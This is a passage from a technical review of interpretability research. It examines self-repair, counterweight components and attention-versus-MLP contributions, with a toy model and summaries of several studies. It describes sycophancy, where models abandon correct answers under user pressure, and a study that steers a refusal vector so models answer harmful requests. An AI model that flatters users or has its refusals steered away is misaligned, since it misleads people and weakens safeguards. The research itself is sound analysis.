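Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, zero ablation reduced the scale on every token they examined, while replacing the head's output with output from unrelated text reduced it on 91% of tokens.

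A probe that reads the raw residual stream avoids this final rescaling. But any layers between the ablated head and the probe still rescale their inputs, so their outputs can change for the same reason.

### Counterweights

Neuron M is inactive until N's output drops. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that apparent self-repair usually comes instead from components they call counterweights, which oppose a signal all the time but oppose it less when it weakens.

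We can see the difference by replacing M with a neuron C that has activation max(0, x2) and output vector (0, −0.5). C cancels half of the trait signal that reaches it. The table shows the effect of gradually reducing N's activation.

| Activation of N | M writes to x2 | Score with M | C writes to x2 | Score with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 0 | 3.5 | −1.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 2.75 | −1.375 | 1.375 |
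| 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.0 | −0.625 | 0.625 |
| 0 (ablated) | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Removing N completely lowers the score by 1.5 in both cases, so an ordinary ablation can't distinguish M from C. The intermediate values do distinguish them, because the score falls to 2.0 and then levels off with M, but falls in a straight line with C.

The two cases also call for different conclusions about N. With M, all 3 points that N writes reach the score in the intact network, so the ablation underestimates N's contribution. With C, which already cancels half of N's output in the intact network, 1.5 is a fair measure of N's net contribution. A projection map of the normal run can help distinguish the cases, because C's entry is −1.75 and M's is zero.

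Ahmad and colleagues had four chat models judge whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. They set these neurons to a series of values instead of removing them. On their dose scale, λ = 1 is the neuron's normal activation, λ = −1 is its activation on the other statement in the pair, and λ = 0 is halfway between the two.

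At each dose, they swapped a later component's activation for its value on the other statement, with the core neurons shifted by a matching dose there too. The resulting fall in the model's preference for the right verdict is the later component's contribution, which they modelled as a straight line:

contribution = baseline + γλ

A counterweight has a negative γ, so its contribution rises as the core signal weakens. A component with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

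Of the 81 later components tested, 52 were counterweights, 16 were relays and 13 had no reliable slope. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, with an out-of-sample R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with a core neuron's output vector tended to have steeper slopes. In GPT-2 Small, the contributions of seven of the ten testable heads in the Mary-and-John circuit followed a straight line, and all seven heads were counterweights.

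The dose scale also helps explain why ordinary ablations give noisy results. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 5 on its false partner. Zeroing the neuron on the true statement moves its activation far past the false statement's value, a dose of −11. Zeroing it on the false statement moves its activation away from the true statement's value, a dose of +11. The same ablation therefore reverses the true-or-false signal on one prompt and exaggerates it on the other.

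The results are good evidence that counterweights exist and act before any ablation, but weaker evidence that they explain self-repair in general. The main experiment covered one task at one token, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output vectors promoted or suppressed words related to truth. The straight line also holds only within the neurons' natural range, and zero ablation can fall far outside it.

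They also fitted the lines to averages over hundreds of prompts. If a neuron like M switches on at a different dose for each prompt, its average response could look fairly straight even though its response to each prompt bends sharply. Checking individual prompts would help rule this out.

The two accounts of self-repair overlap. Rushing and Nanda found small sets of neurons that normally erase part of what earlier components write and erase less after an ablation, as a counterweight would. The accounts differ more on normalisation, which explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. But Ahmad and colleagues swapped activations between similar statements, which does not necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream, whereas removing a head often does.

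### Heads that react to sycophantic personas

*Gotta Catch them all* looks for heads behind three kinds of sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B. System prompts told the model to play someone who wants harmony, someone who flatters others to gain approval, or someone who fears conflict. The researchers compared each persona with a neutral one in the same 948 situations. They then zeroed 96 heads one at a time and used KL divergence to measure how much the next-token predictions changed.

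Head 10 in layer 22 changed in almost the same way under all three personas. Its attention to the persona description rose by 22 to 23 percentage points, while its output became weaker than under the neutral persona. The paper calls it the closest thing to a general gate for sycophancy, but zeroing it changed the predictions very little (a KL divergence of 0.002 to 0.005).

Replacing this head's output with its average changed the predictions only about a tenth as much as zeroing it. This seems to be because the head's output is much the same on all the prompts in the average. The paper instead treats the large ratio between the two effects as a sign that the head carries information specific to the persona, which seems less likely.

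Zeroing is also a poor test of a head that becomes less active when the trait is present because, like neuron S in the previous section, the head may have its main effect through what it stops writing. Restoring its output from the neutral run would test this.

The researchers suggest that ablating the head in layer 26 has little effect because the head only reacts to a persona already present in the residual stream. This is plausible, but we would also expect a small effect if later components compensated for the head. Comparing the projection maps before and after the ablation would help distinguish the two explanations.

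**Removing heads in pairs.** The study also compared the effect of removing two heads together with the sum of their separate effects. These results are for the harmony-seeking persona:

| Heads | Sum of separate effects | Effect of removing both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L22H9 and L22H3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 |
| L22H10 and L22H11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 |
| L22H3 and L18H5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 |

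Two components that back each other up should have a ratio above 1, because removing either one alone does little damage. In the toy model, the ratio for N and M is 2. *Gotta Catch them all* describes pairs with a ratio below 1 as backups for each other, but such a ratio is more typical of components on the same path, such as head A and neuron N, or of components whose effects cancel. Removing heads 10 and 11 together changed the predictions less than removing head 11 alone (0.004 compared with 0.011), which suggests that their effects cancel.

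A high ratio isn't clear evidence of cooperation or backup here either, because KL divergence grows with roughly the square of the change in the logits when that change is small. If two heads have the same effect on the logits and their effects add, removing both produces four times the KL divergence of removing one, which gives a ratio of 2. A signed logit difference or probe score would avoid this problem.

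Removing more heads also changed the result. For the same persona, removing the top six heads together had an effect of 0.006, while removing the top ten had an effect of 0.070. By the paper's estimate, that is still only 4.4% of the effect of a full layer, so even ten heads seem to account for little of the total.

### Compensation or a widely spread ability?

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned chat models to report when someone had added a concept vector to their residual stream. The fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B detected 91% of these additions for concepts it had not seen in training. Removing the five most important heads in any one layer after the one where the vector was added changed its detection rate by less than 3%.

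The researchers consider this consistent with self-repair. However, five heads are only 2.4% of the 208 heads in the 13 layers after the injection. If the ability is spread evenly over all 208, removing five would have a small effect even without compensation.

They also froze attention outputs at their values from a run without the added vector, first in two layers and then in more, up to all 13. For the concept "anger", the model's probability of reporting a detection fell from 0.72 to 0.54 with two layers frozen, and to 0.39 with all 13 frozen. Without the added vector, it was 0.35.

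Frozen attention layers can't compensate for one another, so the gradual decline suggests that many layers contribute. The pattern was less regular for "fear", where freezing the first two layers raised the probability from 0.50 to 0.54. The MLPs were never frozen, so their outputs could still change. The experiment tested an ability learned through fine-tuning, and a personality trait may depend on fewer layers.

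### Mean ablation in 70-billion-parameter models

Pandey had a similar problem with the heads shared between sycophancy and factual lying. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the outputs of all 57 shared heads with their averages raised sycophancy by 3.5 percentage points (confidence interval −10 to +17), no clearer an effect than removing random heads had. But patching the same heads changed the logit difference between agreeing and disagreeing by a statistically significant −0.74. In Llama-3.3-70B, patching changed it by 3.73, compared with 0.12 for random heads.

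Pandey attributes the Llama-3.1 result to redundancy, since the 57 heads are about 1% of the model's 5,120. Patching can still have an effect in a redundant network because it can push the signal in the opposite direction instead of just removing it. Suppose ten heads each write 1, and a later neuron gives the same output whenever the total is at least 5. Removing three heads leaves a total of 7, so the neuron's output doesn't change. Replacing their outputs with −1 from the opposite prompt brings the total to 4, so the neuron's output can fall.

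Redundancy is a less convincing explanation for Llama-3.3-70B's result. Pandey attributes it to the model's low starting rate of sycophancy, 3.5%, which left little room for change. But removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised the rate by 27 points, so the rate had plenty of room to rise. Mean ablation also scored −20.1% on Pandey's measure of whether the heads are necessary, compared with −3.4% for random heads. That looks more like an effect in the unexpected direction than no effect.

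The two results also use different metrics: mean ablation is scored by the change in how often the model agrees, and patching by the change in logits, which can be large without changing the answer. Testing both interventions on the same prompts with both metrics would make it easier to tell whether other heads are compensating.

### Designing a better ablation

One can **remove groups of components**, ablating the original component together with those that offset its loss. The projection maps from the normal and ablated runs identify these. In the toy model, this means removing M along with N. Izawa and colleagues ablated persona heads cumulatively across several layers, which also made it harder for backups in those layers to compensate. However, removing larger groups is more likely to damage the model in general.

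One can shift a component's output from its trait value to its neutral value in four or five steps, rather than setting it straight to zero. Plotting the later components' entries at each step can distinguish a backup, which switches on at some point, from a counterweight, which responds throughout. It is best to plot some individual prompts as well as the average.

If M is frozen at its normal value of zero, ablating N lowers the score by the full 3 points. Freezing every later component reproduces the projection map and hides the effects of heads that supply a cue, such as head A. Freezing one suspected backup at a time, or freezing attention and MLP layers separately, is more informative.

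**Remove only the trait direction.** Instead of zeroing a head's whole output o, one can subtract the part that lies along the trait vector:

new output = o − ((w · o) / (w · w)) w

A head that writes (4, 2) in the toy model would then write (4, 0). This preserves the head's contribution along the first coordinate, which reduces the risk of mistaking general damage for an effect on the trait. It doesn't prevent compensation, because M still responds to the missing trait signal. The edit also has no effect on head A, which supplies the cue but writes nothing along the trait direction. Pandey removed the sycophancy direction from the residual stream, which affected every component that wrote along it, so the intervention did not test individual heads.

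Random heads are a better control when they are matched to the heads being studied. In Pandey's test on Mixtral-8x7B, zeroing randomly chosen heads changed the logit difference by 0.73, about a quarter of the change from zeroing random heads whose output matrices were matched in size to those of the shared heads. Using unmatched heads as the control would therefore have made the shared heads look much more distinctive than they were. Matching by layer also helps, because a head in an early layer has more components after it that can compensate for its removal.

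## Whether attention or MLP layers do most of the work

In the toy model, the MLP has the larger direct effect on the probe score, but attention has a slightly larger total effect. Neuron N directly contributes 3 of the 3.5 points, and the two heads together contribute 0.5. Setting N to its neutral value removes only 3 points, while setting both heads to their neutral outputs removes all 3.5, because N no longer receives the cue it responds to.

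When the trait comes from the prompt, this second comparison can never rank MLP layers above attention. Suppose the trait run and the neutral run have different system prompts but read the same reply. Both runs start from the same embedding at every reply token, and an MLP layer processes only the vector at its own position, so any difference between the runs must arrive through attention. Setting every attention output at the reply tokens to its neutral value therefore removes the whole difference, whatever the trait.

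We therefore learn very little from knowing that a trait depends on attention in this sense. It is more useful to ask how much of the trait direction the MLP layers write, and at which tokens. The argument also fails when the trait has another source, such as fine-tuned weights or a vector that a researcher adds at every token.

### Reading a trait and changing it

Researchers often compare heads by training a separate linear probe on each head's output and mapping the accuracies in a table, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. As with HeadScore, a head can have high probe accuracy even if no later layer uses its output. In the toy model, heads A and B and neuron N all have nonzero output on the trait prompt and zero output on the neutral one. A probe on any of them would be 100% accurate, although they contribute 0, 0.5 and 3 to the score, respectively.

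*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) used these maps to study models that abandon a correct answer under pressure. The model answers a question, the user says something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model answers again. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong, Gemma-3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 21% of the questions and kept its right answer on 31%. It got the rest wrong at first.

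Probes on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and probes on the MLP outputs reached 97.3% around layer 10. Among probes on individual attention heads, only a few in the middle layers had high accuracy. No head could do noticeably better than the residual stream's 99.6%, so these accuracies don't support Genadi and colleagues' claim that the sycophancy signal is most linearly separable in the attention heads. They do show that a few heads hold most of the readable information. The information could be spread just as unevenly across MLP neurons, but a single probe on each MLP layer would not reveal it.

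They then steered the activations at each place along its probe's direction. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that the models gave up when challenged.

| Steering | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Selected heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| MLP | 43.9 | 44.4 |
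| MLP, random direction | 42.6 | 44.7 |
| Residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

The MLP probes were highly accurate, but steering along their directions controlled behaviour no better than steering along random ones.

Steering the heads helped much more in Llama than in Gemma, where the improvement could easily be chance. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions. On that assumption, Gemma would have given up 31 of 90 correct answers with steering and 35 of 86 without it, and Llama 21 of 84 with steering and 44 of 85 without it. Steering the same heads also lowered the share of correct answers given up on two other sets of questions, but only by 1 to 8 percentage points.

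The comparison also gave the heads some advantages. Genadi and colleagues tuned both the number of heads and the steering strength, but mostly steered the MLPs one layer at a time. When they steered four MLP layers in Llama, the accuracy of its first answers fell from 51.8% to 41.5%. However, they kept the strength per layer the same, so the total steering was roughly four times as strong as with one layer. The results suggest that heads are a good place to intervene against this kind of sycophancy, as Izawa and colleagues found for personas, but do not show that heads normally contribute most to producing it.

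### The token that carries the cue

The choice of token can also change the answer. Suppose that in the toy model, an earlier MLP neuron, E, writes head A's cue at a system prompt token. Head A then copies the cue to the reply token, where we read the probe score. If we swap activations only at the reply token, E has no effect and A has an effect of 3. If we swap activations at both tokens, E also has an effect of 3.

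Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, found something similar in a real model. They told Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to answer multiple-choice questions as, for example, a "good", "dumb" or "Asian" student, changing only that one word of the prompt. They picked questions that the model got right with one persona and wrong with another, then copied one layer's activations from the right run into the wrong run. Their metric was the rise in the correct option's logit minus the average rise across all four options.

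Swapping activations at every token had the largest effects in the early MLP layers (1 to 3) and the middle attention layers (9 to 11) for all ten pairs of personas. In the first MLP layer, swapping activations at the persona word alone had almost as much effect as swapping them at every token. This one-word swap had much less effect in the second MLP layer and little or none in later ones, as we would expect if attention had by then moved the information to other tokens. The one-word swap was not tested on attention layers.

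Poonia and Jain swapped individual heads and found eight that helped the right answer and four that hurt it. Several of these heads attended more strongly to words for racial identities than to words for other personas. When Poonia and Jain replaced the MLP activations for a racial or colour-based persona with those for a persona such as "good student", these heads attended to the persona word much less. This suggests the first MLP layer affects where the heads attend as well as what they copy.

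However, only the MLP layers near the end of the network affected the answer directly, not the early ones. The graph of direct effects covers only MLP layers, so it cannot show whether late attention layers also had a direct effect.

The first MLP layer has a large total effect partly because of its place in the network. The two prompts differ only in the persona word, and nearly everything the model does with that word depends on the first layer's output. The behaviour was also subtle, with negative personas lowering the probability of the right answer by an average of only 0.0027 compared with positive ones. The patching used only questions where the persona changed the answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first attention layer and the 18th MLP layer also had large effects, so the pattern varies between models.

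### Signals already present at the last token

Attention contributes less when information does not have to move between token positions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied whether Gemma-3-27B can detect when a researcher adds a concept vector, such as one for "bread", to its residual stream. This ability is not a trait, but the study tested attention and MLP layers in the same way. With the vector added at layer 37 of 62, the model reported an "injected thought" in about 39% of trials across 500 concepts, and never without an injection.

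The researchers replaced the output of one layer at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing any attention layer's output had little effect, but replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP cut the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%. They also copied each component's activations from an injected run into an ordinary one, and only the layer 45 MLP significantly raised the detection rate. A gradient-based attribution of the same effect also ranked layer 45 highest among the MLP layers.

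Using transcoders, the researchers traced much of this effect to features that promote the answer "No". The highest-ranked feature was most active without an injection and became less active as the injection grew stronger. Restoring the top features to their normal activity during an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. A large number of earlier features, each with a small effect, normally suppress the highest-ranked feature. Removing all the suppressing features the researchers had identified roughly doubled its activity.

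The setup probably favours the MLPs. If the injected vector is already present at the token where the model answers, attention heads don't have to move it there. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a related experiment that injected the vector only into an earlier turn of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The signal could then reach the answer only through attention, so repeating the layer ablations in that setup would test attention more fairly.

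The study's test of individual heads was also weak. For the 50 heads with the highest attribution scores, the researchers trained probes on the residual stream before and after each head's output to predict which concepts the model would detect. Adding a head's output lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on average. But a classifier that saw only the injected vectors was already 75.6% accurate, so a head could use this information without making detection any easier to predict. In the toy model, the residual stream separates the two prompts perfectly after head A writes to it, so this test would show no contribution from neuron N, even though N writes most of the trait.

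Removing one attention layer at a time also lets the others compensate. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's experiment, freezing all the later attention layers together greatly weakened the detection of "anger", so attention layers can matter as a group even if each one seems dispensable.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied another signal that is present from the start. They added a refusal vector at every token to make three models refuse harmless requests, and subtracted it to make them answer harmful ones. They then blocked different routes by which the vector could influence the model. The table shows how many percentage points steering success fell when each route was blocked, averaged over the two tasks.

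| Blocked route | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention scores (where heads attend) | 4.5 | 13.0 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Attention values, all changes | 65.5 | 78.0 | 48.5 | 64.0 |
| Attention values, direct effect of the vector | 47.5 | 62.0 | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| MLP layers, direct effect of the vector | 26.0 | 63.0 | 46.5 | 45.2 |

The last two rows are the fair comparison, because both tests remove only the steering vector itself from a component's input. The averages are almost equal, but attention mattered more in Gemma, MLPs mattered more in Qwen, and Llama showed no difference. The larger figure of 64.0 also includes changes that earlier heads and MLPs made to the attention values. There is no equivalent test for the MLP layers.

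The attention scores probably mattered so little because every token carries the same vector, so a head picks up roughly the same amount of it wherever it attends. Attention scores may well matter more for a trait that depends on one word in the system prompt.

### One head, one neuron or a whole layer

Comparisons between attention and MLPs often use units of different sizes. In Llama-3.1-8B, a head has about 1.3 million weights, counting its share of the key and value matrices, and a neuron has about 12,000. An MLP layer has about four times as many weights as an attention layer. Comparing single heads with single neurons therefore favours attention, while comparing single heads with whole MLP layers favours the MLPs.

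Raw counts of connections can understate the role of MLP layers, because each layer has many attention heads but only one MLP. Cheng and colleagues ranked the connections between components by how much of the steering effect passes through them. In Llama-3.2-3B, 66% of the top 1,000 connections started at an attention head and 24% at an MLP layer. Of all the connections they considered, however, 96% started at a head and only 4% at an MLP layer. Connections starting at an MLP layer were therefore about six times as common in the top 1,000 as their share of all connections would predict. Just over half of the top connections also ended at an MLP.

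Pandey tested whole MLP layers in Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model in the study of sycophancy and factual lying. The shared heads in this model are in layers 50 to 79. Pandey removed 16 MLP layers one at a time, eight from before layer 50 and eight from layers 50 to 79. For each removal, Pandey used 100 sycophancy prompts to measure the change in how far the shared heads' output pointed along the sycophancy direction, and the change in the logit difference between agreeing and disagreeing. The table shows some of the results, and positive numbers in the last column mean more agreement.

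| MLP layer removed | Change in shared heads' output | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.50 | +0.32 |
| 25 | −0.68 | +0.60 |
| 40 | −0.67 | +0.16 |
| 62 | −0.40 | +4.03 |
| 70 | +0.09 | −1.72 |
| 74 | −0.16 | +2.22 |
| 78 | +0.36 | +4.70 |

Removing an MLP layer changed the shared heads' output in 14 of 16 cases, including seven of the eight layers before the heads. The size of this change did not correlate significantly with the effect on the answer (correlation of −0.21). Removing the early layers affected the heads but barely changed the answer, while removing some late layers changed the answer a lot with little effect on the heads. Pandey concludes that late MLPs probably influence the output directly.

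The late layers also had opposing effects. Removing layer 62, 74 or 78 made the model more likely to agree, while removing layer 70 made it less likely. A total for all MLP layers would hide these differences.

This experiment cannot show whether heads or MLPs matter more, because Pandey did not remove any heads in this model. Removing layer 78 had about the same effect (+4.70) as zeroing 51 shared heads in Llama-3.3-70B (+4.60), but these are different models, and one MLP layer of that size has several times as many weights as 51 heads. Layer 78 is also the second-to-last layer, so almost nothing after it can compensate for its removal. The results also don't show whether these layers affect sycophancy in particular or the choice between "yes" and "no" in general.

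### The comparisons side by side

| Study and behaviour | Model | Position | Metric | What the researchers changed | Which side came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genadi and colleagues: giving up a correct answer | Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B | While the model answers | Correct answers given up | Steered selected heads or MLP layers | Heads, clearly only in Llama |
| Poonia and Jain: effect of a persona on answers, total effect | Llama-3.2-1B | All tokens | Correct option's relative logit | Swapped one attention or MLP layer | Neither: early MLPs and middle attention both mattered |
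| Poonia and Jain: the same, direct effect | Llama-3.2-1B | Final output | Correct option's relative logit | Swapped one MLP layer's direct contribution | Late MLPs over early MLPs; no figures for attention |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*: detecting an injected concept | Gemma-3-27B | Layers after the injection; last prompt token for features | Detection rate | Averaged one attention or MLP layer | MLPs, mainly layer 45 |
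| Pandey: agreeing with a mistaken user | Qwen2.5-72B | Last prompt token | Logit of agreeing minus disagreeing | Removed one MLP layer | No comparison: only MLPs tested |
| Cheng and colleagues: steered refusal | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B | All tokens | Steering success | Blocked the vector's direct effect on attention values or MLPs | Equal on average, but varied by model |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different things. Attention clearly mattered more in only one study, which steered a tuned set of heads, and MLPs in only one, which removed whole layers when the signal may already have been at the right token. Neither mattered more overall in the two studies that measured both with similar units and interventions and did not find that one MLP layer stood out.

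The five studies measured whether the model changed its answer, chose the right option, reported an injection, agreed or refused. None measured a trait that runs through a long reply, such as a cheerful tone. Recognising a cue and expressing a trait may use different components, and the studies of expression also disagree with one another. The results on Style Modulation Heads point to attention, the DPO results on toxicity point to MLP neurons, and the emotion circuits included both.

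### Do heads carry the trait and MLPs write it?

In a common account, attention heads carry information about the trait from one token to another, and MLP layers turn that information into the direction that affects the output. Head A and neuron N in the toy model work this way, and so does the "Nobel Peace Prize" example.

The persona experiment supports part of this account. Information about the persona starts at one word, the middle attention layers affect how the model uses it, and late MLP layers directly influence the answer. But the first MLP layer is also important, and it acts before attention moves any of this information, so the order is MLP, attention, then MLP again. Sun and colleagues found a similar order for instruction-following, where heads in the middle layers gathered a signal from early neurons.

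Attention patterns also suggest that some of the work happens before these heads act. Genadi and colleagues compared the 32 heads with the highest probe accuracy in Gemma-3-4B with the 32 lowest. As the model wrote its second answer, the high-accuracy heads attended mainly to the user's disagreement and the model's own apology, while the low-accuracy heads spread their attention over the whole conversation. The high-accuracy heads therefore appear to retrieve information from those two passages. However, the model had already written the apology by then, so these heads may partly be responding to an earlier decision instead of making it.

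Pandey found that the top shared heads in Gemma-2-2B attended to much the same tokens whether the user was right or wrong, mostly punctuation and words from the prompt template such as "Am" and "correct". This is compatible with the finding by Genadi and colleagues, who compared different heads, while Pandey compared the same heads on different prompts. If the heads attend to the same tokens in both cases, the difference in their output must come from the values they copy, so earlier layers must have computed at those tokens whether the user was wrong. The effect of early MLP layers on the shared heads in Qwen2.5-72B fits this explanation.

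Other results do not fit the account. The persona heads that Izawa and colleagues identified wrote strongly along the persona directions. In Qwen, swapping only attention heads restored most of the safe medical advice, although those heads may have passed on what earlier MLPs had written.

Cheng and colleagues show that a head can also convert one direction into another. They passed each steering vector through a head's value and output matrices, which gives a fixed vector that the head writes in varying amounts on every prompt. For one of the refusal vectors in Gemma-2-2B, the words that the original vector most promoted had no clear connection to refusal. After the vector had passed through head 1 in layer 16, the top words included "prohibition" and "forbidding", so the head had made the refusal signal readable without an MLP.

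This is possible because a head multiplies what it copies by matrices, and a matrix can turn any direction into another. A head cannot, this way, respond only when a signal passes some threshold, as neuron N does. The main "No" feature in the introspection study is an example of what MLPs can add. Its activity fell whether the researchers pushed the residual stream along a concept vector or in the opposite direction. A single linear step could not produce this response, because reversing the step's input would reverse its effect.

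The account also leaves out components that oppose the trait, such as the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B and three of the late MLP layers in Qwen2.5-72B.

One could test this account for a particular trait by setting all the MLP outputs at the reply tokens to their neutral values and letting the heads respond normally. The probe score should fall nearly to its neutral level if the heads only carry information, but a large part of it should remain if they write much of the trait themselves. In the toy model, 0.5 of the 3.5 points would remain, all from head B. Repeating the test at the system prompt tokens would show how much the heads depend on what MLPs have written there. Cheng and colleagues ran the closest existing test, but they blocked only the steering vector's direct effect on the MLPs and studied a trait they had added themselves.
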